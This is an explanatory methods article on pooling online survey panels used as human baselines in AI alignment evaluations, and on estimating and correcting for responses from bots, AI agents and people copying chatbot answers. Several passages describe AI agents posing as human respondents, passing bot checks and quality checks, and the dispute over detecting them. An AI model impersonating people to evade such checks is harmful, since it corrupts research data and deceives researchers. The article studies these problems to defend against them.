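# Pooling human survey samples when some respondents are bots or use language models

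## What a pooled human baseline is and how its samples become contaminated

A human baseline is an estimate of how people answer a question, which researchers compare with an artificial intelligence (AI) model's answers to the same question. In evaluations of AI alignment, which test whether AI systems act as people want them to, the baseline often concerns matters of judgement with no answer key, such as whether an action is fair or when an exception to a rule is justified. Researchers usually collect the answers online from paid respondents supplied by a recruitment platform. Each independently recruited sample is called a panel, and a pooled baseline combines several panels into a single estimate. Some answers in these panels now come from automated programs, or from people who copy the reply of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Comparing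 an AI model with the baseline then partly means comparing it with another model.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked people in the United States how acceptable they found an AI-related action, such as letting an AI determine criminal sentences, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The share of people who answer from 5 to 7, meaning they find the action acceptable, is a pooled human baseline. An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times and compare its share of such answers with the human share. Similarly, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 20 moral scenarios to compare the proportion of 132 volunteers who choose to break a rule with a model's probability of breaking it.

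Conclusions about models rest on such figures. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, gave models and crowdworkers the same 1,200 business scenarios and let them follow a company norm, deviate from it or pass the decision to a superior. The models mostly resembled the people, but they resisted appeals to personal gain that swayed the people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot replies. They agreed roughly 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same replies by OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and OpenAI then changed some of the rules where the two diverged. If many participants had asked a chatbot for their rankings, the 80% would partly have measured how often models agree with each other.

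### Why researchers pool several panels

A single panel often yields few answers per item. Eriksson and colleagues had 589 respondents after exclusions, but each rated only 12 of 100 actions. That leaves about 70 answers per action, so a percentage estimated for one action has a standard error of up to six points. In the GAIN benchmark, seven crowdworkers judged each scenario. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found three pervasive faults in human baselines for AI evaluation: small or convenience samples, test sets that differ between humans and models, and failure to report uncertainty.

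Recruiting more respondents from the same platform would reduce only sampling noise, not the bias that arises because platforms attract different people. In the data of *Whose Preferences?* (2024), respondents from Prolific, a platform geared toward academic research, were less conservative and less educated than those from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of online nonprobability surveys* (2016) gave the same questionnaire to nine samples from eight vendors and checked some of the results against government statistics. The most accurate sample was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the second most accurate by 7.2. No platform is best on every measure. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, which compared 13,053 respondents, found that samples built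 on demographic quotas matched the population more closely but contained less attentive and less careful answers. Contamination also varies by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used the same short survey on both Prolific and MTurk and flagged 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of MTurk participants for LLM use.

Pew could rank its vendors because official statistics existed for some of its questions. No census records how many people find it acceptable for an AI to pass sentence, so an evaluator studying that question can't identify the best panel this way and use it alone. The evaluator has to spread the risk over several panels, or at least check how much the answer depends on which panel is used. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran a small check of this kind in *CoVal*. They had built scoring criteria for chatbot replies from one group's views, and they recruited 297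 new people from 31 countries to test whether the scores also predicted outsiders' preferences.

### The two standard pooling models

Suppose panel *j* has *n*ⱼ respondents, of whom a share *y*ⱼ finds the action acceptable. Sampling error gives that share a variance of about *s*ⱼ² = *y*ⱼ(1 − *y*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ. The simpler pooling model assumes that every panel estimates one common value μ, so that the panels differ only by sampling error. The best estimate of μ then weights each panel by the inverse of its variance:

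μ ≈ Σ *w*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = 1/*s*ⱼ²

The standard error of this inverse-variance estimate is 1/√(Σ *w*ⱼ). In an invented example, 40% of 400 respondents in panel A accept the action, and 50% of 1,600 in panel B do. Panel B receives 79% of the weight, and the pooled share is 47.9% with a standard error of 1.1 points.

That standard error is hard to believe when the panels themselves lie ten points apart. A random-effects model drops the common value. Each panel has its own true value θⱼ, and these values come from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-panel standard deviation. The weights become

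*w*ⱼ = 1/(*s*ⱼ² + τ²)

and the rest of the formula stays as it was. To estimate τ, the usual method measures how far the panels scatter around the inverse-variance estimate, with Cochran's statistic *Q* = Σ (*y*ⱼ − μ)²/*s*ⱼ². If sampling error were the only source of scatter, *Q* would on average equal the number of panels minus one. Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, give the formula that turns the excess into an estimate of τ²: writing *v*ⱼ for 1/*s*ⱼ² and *J* for the number of panels,

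τ² ≈ (*Q* − *J* + 1) / (Σ *v*ⱼ − Σ *v*ⱼ² / Σ *v*ⱼ), or zero if this is negative.

For panels A and B, *Q* is 13.2, compared with an expected value of 1 from sampling error alone, and τ is 6.8 points. Two panels are far too few to estimate τ confidently, but they show how it affects the pooled estimate. Because τ is large compared with both sampling errors, the weights become nearly equal (48% and 52%), the pooled share falls to 45.2%, and its standard error rises to 5.0 points.

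The random-effects mean is the centre of a distribution, and on its own it shows little about how much panels disagree. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) illustrated this by comparing eight real clinical trials that agreed closely with 80 artificial ones that conflicted sharply but were constructed to give the same mean and standard error. An evaluator should therefore report τ as well as μ.

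Neither model protects against bias. As Zou and Ding stress, the common-value model assumes that each estimate is unbiased, and the random-effects model assumes that the panels' deviations from the target average out to zero. If contamination shifts most panels' estimates in the same direction, the pooled estimate shifts too under both models, and its standard error doesn't reflect this. The random-effects model also relies on exchangeability, the judgement that nobody could tell in advance which panels will give higher estimates. Higgins and colleagues consider that judgement inappropriate when an important covariate is known. A platform's record of LLM use is arguably such a covariate.

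A hierarchical model applies the random-effects idea to individual answers. Instead of reducing each panel to a share and a variance, the analyst fits one regression to all respondents. Each person in panel *j* accepts the action with probability *p*ⱼ, and the log-odds of the *p*ⱼ follow a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation, τ, are estimated. (This τ is in units of log-odds, so it is not directly comparable with the 6.8 points above.) Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023), in *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, reviewed comparisons of the two methods for clinical trials and found that they agree closely unless most studies are small or record few events. In one data set the methods gave odds ratios of 0.88 and 0.80 because τ was estimated differently in each; when the analysts fixed τ at zero in both, the results coincided. For panels of several hundred people, the choice is mostly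 a matter of convenience. The hierarchical model makes it easier to include facts about individual respondents, but it does not by itself correct for contaminated answers.

### Who or what answers the survey

The oldest problem is careless respondents, who click at random or choose the same option throughout to reach the payment sooner. Kawarada and colleagues included dummy scenarios that stated which action to select, and excluded everyone who failed them. Scripted bots, which fill in surveys by fixed rules without a language model, are also older than ChatGPT. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes them as comparatively easy to detect.

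An AI agent is a language model with control of a web browser. It can read the consent form, interpret the questions, answer them as an assigned persona and hand control back to its owner when a test for bots appears. It follows written instructions well, so a dummy scenario is unlikely to catch it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, an article in the journal *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* (AMPPS), concludes that such agents now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

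The LLM-assisted respondent, a real person who takes some or all answers from a language model, falls between the agent and the attentive person. Rilla and colleagues place assisted respondents and agents on a continuum, from a participant who has the instructions translated to one who delegates the whole study. The AMPPS article divides them in nearly the same way and ranks settings by risk, with writing-heavy tasks the most exposed and supervised or identity-vetted studies less so. A rating item like the one on criminal sentences probably tempts fewer people to consult a chatbot than an essay question would, but it does nothing to stop an agent.

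Researchers disagree about which of these sources matters most. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* attributes most bad data to poor methods and fraudulent people, and treats AI agents as an emerging threat. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a Prolific-funded study that found likely machine-written text in under 1% of responses from 12 companies but in about 16% from a thirteenth. The question is difficult partly because the sources leave similar traces. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. For the main study, the team blocked pasting and added several bot checks, but different participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

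### The contamination equation

All these cases fit one equation, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Let *H* be the distribution of answers that unaided, attentive people give, *M* the distribution of all other answers, and ε the contaminated share, the fraction of responses that come from *M*. Then

observed distribution = (1 − ε) × *H* + ε × *M*

The same relation holds for means. If *h* is the mean answer of unaided people, *m* is the mean contaminated answer, and *y* is the panel mean, then *y* = (1 − ε)*h* + ε*m*, and the error *y* − *h* equals ε(*m* − *h*). The error is therefore proportional to both the contaminated share, ε, and the difference between the contaminated and human means.

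Suppose that 40% of unaided people accept the action on both platforms, that panel A is clean, and that a third of panel B's answers come from chatbots that accept it 70% of the time. Panel B's acceptance rate is then ⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 70% = 50%. The correct baseline is 40%, but inverse-variance pooling gave 47.9% and random effects gave 45.2%. The estimated τ of 6.8 points is meant to measure how much people differ between platforms, but here it is due entirely to contamination.

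Panel B's answers alone do not reveal this history. A contaminated share of one fifth with *m* = 90%, a share of one half with *m* = 60%, and a clean panel in which half the people really accept the action would all produce the same 50%. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) states that valid inference depends on two unknowns, ε and the contaminating distribution, and that the theory often requires symmetric contamination. Answers copied from one family of chatbots have no particular reason to be symmetric in this way. Raising the sample from 1,600 respondents to 160,000 would shrink panel B's standard error from 1.25 points to about 0.13, but the estimate would still center on the same wrong value. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) states formally that, under Huber's model with a constant ε, no estimator converges on the truth as data accumulate unless the analyst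 can assume something about *M*.

Huber's model uses a single contamination rate ε for the whole data set. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) extends it by giving each data point its own rate, and suggests that past performance can often provide an upper limit on those rates. Pooled panels are a simple case, with one rate εⱼ per panel. The rate can also differ between items, because ε is the share of responses that are contaminated, and a respondent who uses an LLM may answer the easy questions without it.

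Rilla and colleagues use the term spillover when people consult no model but behave differently because they expect models to be present, or because using them earlier has changed how they write and think. The equation does not capture this effect, because these people's answers still belong to *H* and spillover changes *H* itself.

### Which people the baseline should describe

Before sorting answers into *H* and *M*, researchers must decide whether the baseline should describe people answering unaided or people answering with the tools they now usually use. The AMPPS article asks when AI mediation should count as an ordinary part of how humans respond, and argues that researchers must specify the "target cognitive system" of each study. If the target is people answering unaided, every answer that a respondent took from a chatbot is contamination, but if it is people using their usual tools,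 some of those answers are data. AI agents that complete a survey alone, scripted bots and careless clicking are contamination in both cases.

One argument for a baseline of unaided people is that an evaluator comparing a model's judgements with human ones learns little from agreement if the human answers already contain the model's judgements. Also, someone who pastes 20 questions into a chatbot to finish a paid survey sooner would not necessarily consult one before forming a view on criminal sentencing. Rilla and colleagues add that LLM answers vary less than human ones and lean toward the norms of Western, educated and rich societies, so they hide disagreement that a baseline should record.

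However, unaided people may become a poor guide to what the public thinks and does. Rilla and colleagues expect LLM use in everyday thinking to become the norm, and they ask at what point assisted behaviour stops counting as pollution. If an evaluator wants to predict how users will receive a model's decision, or how well staff would do a job the model might take over, the relevant comparison is people using their LLM tools, because few of them are in a situation where those tools are banned.

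The second target is hard to measure because online panels show how people use LLMs when they are paid per survey, and that rate may be well above or below their use in ordinary decisions. The target also changes whenever people switch chatbots or a company updates one, so last year's baseline may be out of date. For a test of whether a model shares human judgements, unaided people are the better default. An evaluator who instead wants to measure people with their usual tools should define which tools count as usual before collecting data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for a description of the resources human participants had during the test. Survey researchers can similarly ask each respondent about LLM use and keep the answer with the data, which allows an estimate for either target to the extent that respondents admit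 their use.

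## How much contamination to expect from each recruitment platform

An evaluator rarely knows a panel's contaminated share ε in advance, but published prevalence studies can narrow it to a plausible range. Their headline rates run from under 1% to over 80%, largely because the studies measure different things, none of which is ε itself. Some report the share of people who have ever used a chatbot on a survey, others the share of submissions that contain chatbot output, and others the share of respondents who fail a test for automation.

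### Early estimates from writing tasks

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers one dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, a task chosen because it is laborious for a person and easy for an LLM. Around 1 June 2023 they collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. They trained a classifier on other summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people for an older study and some produced by ChatGPT. It gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability of being machine-written above 50%, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. The two 95% confidence intervals, which account for sampling error, together stretch from 20% to 61%.

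Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) repeated their summarisation task on Prolific four to six weeks later, with 161 workers. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, they estimated that LLMs wrote 33% to 35% of the summaries, depending on how they allowed for the classifier's errors. They also randomly assigned 720 workers to versions of the task with different deterrents or none. Without any deterrent, the estimated share was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use an LLM and the abstract appeared as an image, which prevented copying. Asking people to summarise in their own words had no clear effect.

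Self-reports missed most of the LLM use in that experiment. Strict heuristics identified 31 workers as LLM users, and only 11 of them admitted it afterwards. Another common figure for Prolific also relies on self-reports. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users whether they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions, and nearly a third said yes. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), about a quarter of the respondents used them sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. This figure may also be too low because some users didn't admit it, although the researchers promised that an admission would not affect their eligibility for later studies. But it counts everyone who has ever used an LLM this way, so the share of answers that came from an LLM was probably well below a third.

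Researchers' own impressions are even harder to convert into a contamination rate. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed LLM-generated answers, but this doesn't measure how many answers were affected in each study. Nine of the 155 researchers (5.8%) admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which is a more useful number.

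### Why most workers can use a chatbot while few submissions contain one

For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recontacted Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had earlier donated their ChatGPT histories, and asked them to upload their Prolific records as well. The team then matched the two by time. A submission counted as assisted if ChatGPT's output during the task answered, or materially contributed to, some part of it. An OpenAI model classified the submissions, and its judgements matched a human coder's on 88 of 100.

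Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT in this way at least once between December 2022 and February 2026. But only 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions (about 1,750 per worker) were assisted, or 1.0% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%). Assisted submissions were not usually produced entirely by ChatGPT, since 40% involved a single exchange with it.

The 1% may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It may also be too low, because three quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, whose logs the team did not collect, and because people who cheat often may be unwilling to hand over their records. It is somewhat reassuring that the workers who declined to upload their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but both groups had already been willing to donate their chats.

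Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. Of those they asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. They also ran a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many of several statements are true, which hides their answer to the sensitive one. This gave an estimate of 14%. Both figures look too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those have used it on a study, as among the donors, the true share is at least 43%. A panel's own question about LLM use is therefore likely to underestimate it.

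The 1% average covers more than 127,000 studies, few of which resemble the summary-writing task, so it is compatible with a third of summaries being machine-written. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Surveys with some open questions seem to fall between 1% and a third. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) logged keystrokes in mid-2025 and found that about 9% of Prolific participants used LLMs, close to the 8% in *A Penny for Your Prompts*.

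Participants also use AI to answer closed questions. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed set, and 55% involved attitudes, evaluations or other personal responses. Questions like the one on AI and criminal sentences fall into both categories. Prolific's detector for LLM-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss a rating chosen by a chatbot. The risk of losing payment does little to deter AI use, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the team could confirm that the instructions had prohibited AI.

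The 21 heaviest users of assistance among the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the assisted share falls from 1.0% to 0.4%. A panel's ε thus depends partly on whether such people happen to join it. Two panels from the same platform may even contain the same heavy users.

### The dispute over AI agents

The ChatGPT histories cover only people who consult a chatbot. Two 2026 preprints report rates of AI agents, and the rates differ greatly. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents under 13 conditions on 10 platforms. (Retraction Watch's account of the study describes the 13 conditions as 13 companies.) They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in at most 1% on every other platform.

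In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that separated verified people from three AI agents. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed the tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. The Association for Psychological Science reports rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. Both teams find MTurk far worse than Prolific, but Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' rates are about three times as high as the other team's on MTurk and at least six times as high on Prolific.

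Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Gordon and colleagues relied mainly on an automated check of the respondent's browser session. According to Verasight (2026), a panel vendor whose respondents took part in the study, the check monitors automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools, navigation patterns and session data. A person who reads a question and types it into a chatbot on a phone leaves none of these signs. Prolific, which built the check, released a separate tool for such copying in May 2025. Gordon and colleagues also found evidence of people using LLMs, particularly on open-ended or difficult items, but their figure of 1% or less covers only agents, so it cannot serve as an estimate of ε.

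The seven-platform rates have the opposite weakness, because a failed test does not prove that an agent was present. Even if the 2.4% false-positive rate holds online, it accounts for more than a third of the 6% on Prolific. The false-positive rate may well be higher online, where people are more distracted than in a supervised room and some misrepresent who they are. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated MTurk accounts with a record of bad data between 2018 and 2023. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 96% of these respondents used the Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, and that when his team interviewed suspected bots by video, they found people. These people would still count towards ε, but as fraudulent respondents, not as agents.

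The samples also differ. The two sets of platforms only partly overlap, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that his study used participants with high approval ratings. An evaluator who recruits without filtering on approval ratings should expect more contamination.

The study's funding has also drawn criticism. Gordon and one co-author work for Prolific, which funded the study, and a third author used to advise the firm. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth College political scientist who showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete a survey and evade the usual quality checks, declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody could verify its claims, because the firm had not made the detector available to outside researchers. Prolific does have a financial stake. According to its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*,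 the firm credits customers with twice the cost of every submission that its check flags, so a high rate of detections would be expensive. Bradley (2026), the firm's chief executive, also uses the study in *The AI agent debate in online research* to promote the kind of panel Prolific runs. He puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on such panels and $74.43 on marketplaces.

Gordon accepts that agents can complete surveys, but he called the media attention to Westwood's paper "a bit hyperbolic" and far removed from what happens on the platforms. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which Gordon co-wrote, gives the fuller argument. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Gordon and his colleagues distinguish an agent that completes a survey after its owner supplies the link from one that operates inside a managed panel, where it must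 build up an account history and avoid checks on its device and behaviour over many studies. They say that Westwood demonstrated only the first kind and that nobody in this debate has tested the second. They also object that he withheld his agent's code. Both sides rely partly on software that outsiders cannot inspect.

Prolific's check did well in a narrow pilot test, correctly classifying 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people. The AI systems were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent that Prolific had made, and an agent designed to evade the check might be harder to detect. Some evidence suggests that few such agents are at work. The flagged responses in the main study were poor in comprehension and consistency, whereas the chatbots that the team ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues conclude that most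 of the flagged responses came from traditional scripted bots. However, a well-made agent that passed the check would not appear among the flagged responses.

CloudResearch, a competitor of Prolific with a similar commercial interest, also reports low contamination. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports the first confirmed AI agents on CloudResearch's platforms and puts them at less than 0.1% of traffic. Most were easy to catch, but a few were highly capable.

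Weaker signs of bots, such as unusual response times, can mislead. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their own Prolific data sets because of its response times. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, argued that unusual response times do not imply bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) concedes this for that data set but maintains that the danger is real.

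Agents probably made up about 1% or less of responses on Prolific and similar panels in early 2026, though the evidence doesn't rule out a few percent. On MTurk, at least a tenth of responses were automated in some way.

### Careless and fraudulent people

On many platforms, inattentive answers are probably the largest part of ε. Gordon and colleagues found that the type of platform affected the quality of human answers several times more than agents or LLM assistance did. Quality was highest on direct panels, whose operators recruit and manage their own respondents, and lowest on marketplaces, which pass on respondents from many suppliers. Hybrids fell in between.

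Absolute levels of contamination are less certain. Justin Sulik, one of Gordon's co-authors, told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. CloudResearch, which sells screening tools, reports in its slides that 18% to 32% of respondents on three unnamed platforms were problematic or fraudulent.

Probability-based panels draw their members at random from a list of the whole population, so nobody can volunteer for them. Pew Research Center's *Appendix: What are bogus respondents?* (2026) reports that inattentive respondents make up only a small fraction of such samples, whereas samples that anyone can join attract people who rush through as many surveys as possible for the rewards. But random selection does not stop a genuine member from asking a chatbot for answers.

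### Setting a prior range for each panel

An evaluator should write down a range for each panel's ε before looking at its answers, starting from how the platform obtains its respondents. The brand name may not reveal this, because some survey firms buy much of their sample from marketplaces. A panel sourced this way should get the marketplace range. The platform type gives a range for careless, fraudulent and scripted responses. LLM answers, whether from agents or from people using an LLM, need a separate range because careless people and chatbots tend to give different answers and so shift the baseline differently. This second range depends on both the platform and the task.

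The table gives example ranges for a survey in late 2026, before any exclusions. **The ranges are judgements, not results from any study.** Each component range should have a roughly 90% chance of containing the true share. All figures are percentages of responses.

| Panel type | Careless, fraudulent or scripted | LLM, closed choice | LLM, open text | Total ε, closed choice | Total ε, open text |
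|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based panel | 1–5 | 0–3 | 1–10 | 1–8 | 2–15 |
| Direct panel, such as Prolific | 3–10 | 0–5 | 2–20 | 3–15 | 5–30 |
| Marketplace | 10–30 | 1–10 | 5–30 | 11–40 | 15–60 |
| MTurk without screening | 10–30 | 10–30 | 30–60 | 20–60 | 40–90 |

For direct panels, the LLM range for closed-choice questions runs from almost zero, in line with the ChatGPT histories, to a little below the 6% of Prolific respondents who failed the AI tests. The range for open text is centred near the 8% and 9% found in surveys with open questions. MTurk's ranges are wide because the evidence conflicts: 11–16% in the browser check, 40% in the seven-platform tests, 33–46% on the summarisation task, and 83.7% of only 49 people in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. The LLM ranges for marketplaces and probability-based panels are little more than guesses based on the other rows.

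Each total range runs from the sum of the two lower ends to the sum of the two upper ends. For the rating item on criminal sentences, a Prolific panel's ranges of 3–10% and 0–5% add up to 3–15%. This method assumes both kinds of contamination are high together or low together, so the totals are somewhat wider than strict 90% ranges.

These figures may need adjusting for the task. If respondents have to write long texts or summarise documents, the upper end for LLM use on a direct panel should rise to about 35%, as in the early Prolific study. If the survey explicitly tells respondents not to use an LLM and makes copying difficult, the evaluator can multiply the open-text LLM range by about 0.6, based on the reduction in the experiment with 720 workers. No comparable experiment supports a discount for closed questions.

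The survey date matters mainly for the LLM columns, which can be set close to zero for data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For 2023 and 2024, the ranges for assisted people still apply, since Sehgal and colleagues found no trend in assistance over more than three years, but agents were hardly a concern. Future surveys need a higher upper estimate. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. A workable rule, again a judgement, is to raise the upper end of the LLM range by half for every year between the newest evidence and the survey, and to leave the lower end unchanged.

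Excluding suspected bogus respondents lowers the expected range of contamination but does not bring it to zero. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improves data quality, but that no single method does so reliably. The evaluator should record whether a range applies before or after screening, to avoid subtracting the same respondents twice.

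Some of the pooling methods need a probability distribution instead of a range. One simple choice is a normal distribution for the log-odds of ε, logit(ε) = ln(ε/(1 − ε)). If *L* and *U* are the ends of the range, then

mean = (logit(*L*) + logit(*U*)) / 2

standard deviation = (logit(*U*) − logit(*L*)) / 3.29

This distribution places 5% of the probability below *L* and 5% above *U*. For the Prolific panel's range of 3–15%, the mean is −2.61 and the standard deviation 0.53, so the median ε is 6.9%. For an unscreened MTurk panel with a range of 20–60%, the median is 38%.

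The evaluator should treat contamination as correlated across panels from the same platform, rather than draw each panel's ε independently from such a distribution. If the true contaminated share is near 15% in one Prolific panel, it is probably also high in another from the same month, because both recruit from the same pool of workers. The evaluator can give the platform one shared value of ε and allow each panel a small deviation from it. With independent draws, the model's errors would average out across five Prolific panels as if the panels were unrelated.

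## Which way contaminated answers move the baseline

A panel's error depends on its contaminated share ε and on how far contaminated answers are from human ones. That error's effect on an evaluation also depends on where the tested model's answer lies.

### How the measured gap shrinks

In the contamination equation, *y* = (1 − ε)*h* + ε*m*, *y* is the panel's mean answer, *h* that of unaided people and *m* that of contaminated responses. Let *t* be the tested model's mean answer to the same question. The evaluator wants to know the gap *t* − *h* but observes *t* − *y*. Suppose that the contaminated answers come from the tested model itself, or from one that answers the same way, so that *m* = *t*. Then

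*t* − *y* = *t* − (1 − ε)*h* − ε*t* = (1 − ε)(*t* − *h*)

The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the panel's answers that came from the model. Suppose the acceptance rate for an action is 40% among people and 80% in the model's answers. If the model supplied 30% of the panel's answers, the panel mean is 52% and the measured gap is 28 points instead of 40.

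Other measures of agreement shift in the same direction, and some shift faster. Squared differences shrink by a factor of (1 − ε)², so 30% contamination cuts a mean squared error roughly in half. Evaluators who use many questions often report the correlation between human and model averages. If the two sets of averages are equally spread out and have a true correlation of 0.50, 30% contamination on every question raises the measured correlation to 0.73.

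The error favours the conclusion that a model matches people. Suppose an evaluator counts a model as matching if it is within 10 points of people. A model that accepts the action 52% of the time, against 40% for people, should fail, but with 20% contamination the measured gap shrinks from 12 points to 9.6 and the model passes. A claim that the model differs from people is safer, because contamination can only shrink the gap as long as *m* = *t*. Apart from sampling error, a measured gap of 30 points then means a true gap of at least 30. Detecting the smaller gap with the same statistical power takes about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many respondents, which is 56% more at ε = 20%.

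Kawarada and colleagues found both a general resemblance and a difference between models and people in their study of business scenarios. If some of their crowdworkers consulted a chatbot, the models' resistance to appeals to personal gain was probably even more unusual than it looked, but the general resemblance may be overstated. The overstatement need not be large. If chatbots had supplied 10% of the rankings in OpenAI's collective alignment study and agreed with OpenAI's ranking model 95% of the time, the agreement rate among unaided participants would have been 78% instead of the reported 80%.

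Contamination can also distort comparisons over time. If the share of contaminated answers rises every year, successive models will seem to get closer to human judgement even if neither the models nor the people have changed.

### The six-panel example

An invented data set lets us compare pooling methods on the same numbers. It has six panels of 500 respondents each. In every panel, 40% of unaided people accept an action (*h*), and 80% of contaminated answers accept it (*m*). The tested model also accepts it 80% of the time, so the true gap between the model and unaided people is 40 points. The panels differ only in the share of answers that are contaminated.

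| Panel | Contaminated share (ε) | Expected share accepting (*y*) | Measured gap to the model | Share of inverse-variance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40.8% | 39.2 points | 16.8% |
| 2 | 5% | 42.0% | 38.0 points | 16.6% |
| 3 | 10% | 44.0% | 36.0 points | 16.4% |
| 4 | 30% | 52.0% | 28.0 points | 16.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 56.0% | 24.0 points | 16.4% |
| 6 | 60% | 64.0% | 16.0 points | 17.6% |

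These are expected values. Results from real panels of this size would vary around them with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so an evaluator who saw only the answers could hardly tell panels 1, 2 and 3 apart.

The plain average of the six panels is 49.8%, so the measured gap is 30.2 points instead of the true 40. The average contaminated share, 24.5%, gives the same figure, because 40 × (1 − 0.245) = 30.2. Inverse-variance pooling gives 49.9% with a standard error of 0.9 points. A random-effects model gives 49.8% with a standard error of 3.8 points. Its estimate of the between-panel standard deviation τ is 9.0 points, even though unaided people are identical in all six panels. The model's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 42% to 57%, but still excludes the true value of 40%.

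The contaminated shares fall within the earlier ranges for closed questions, from 2% for a probability-based panel to 60% for unscreened MTurk. The example is harsher than most real data in one respect, because it treats every contaminated answer as if it came from the tested model. On a real marketplace, much of the contamination comes from careless clicking.

### How uniform answers raise a panel's weight

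Panel 6 is the most contaminated and receives the largest inverse-variance weight. For a yes/no question, the variance of a panel's share depends only on the share and is greatest at 50%, so a panel that contamination has pushed well past 50% looks slightly more precise than the others. Here, this changes the weight by only about one percentage point.

It can be much larger on a rating scale, where chatbots may give nearly the same rating every time. If σₕ² is the variance of unaided people's ratings and σₘ² that of the contaminated ratings, the variance within a panel is

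(1 − ε)σₕ² + εσₘ² + ε(1 − ε)(*m* − *h*)²

The last term is the extra spread from the difference between the two groups' means. Suppose that on a seven-point scale people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, contaminated ratings have one of 0.5, and ε is 40%. If the two means are one point apart, the panel's variance falls from 4 to 2.74 and its weight rises by 46%. If they are 2.5 points apart, the extra spread offsets the smaller spread of the contaminated ratings and the weight stays the same, and if they are further apart, the weight falls. Inverse-variance pooling therefore gives more weight to a panel whose contamination shifts answers moderately, which is also the kind of contamination an evaluator is least likely to notice in a histogram.

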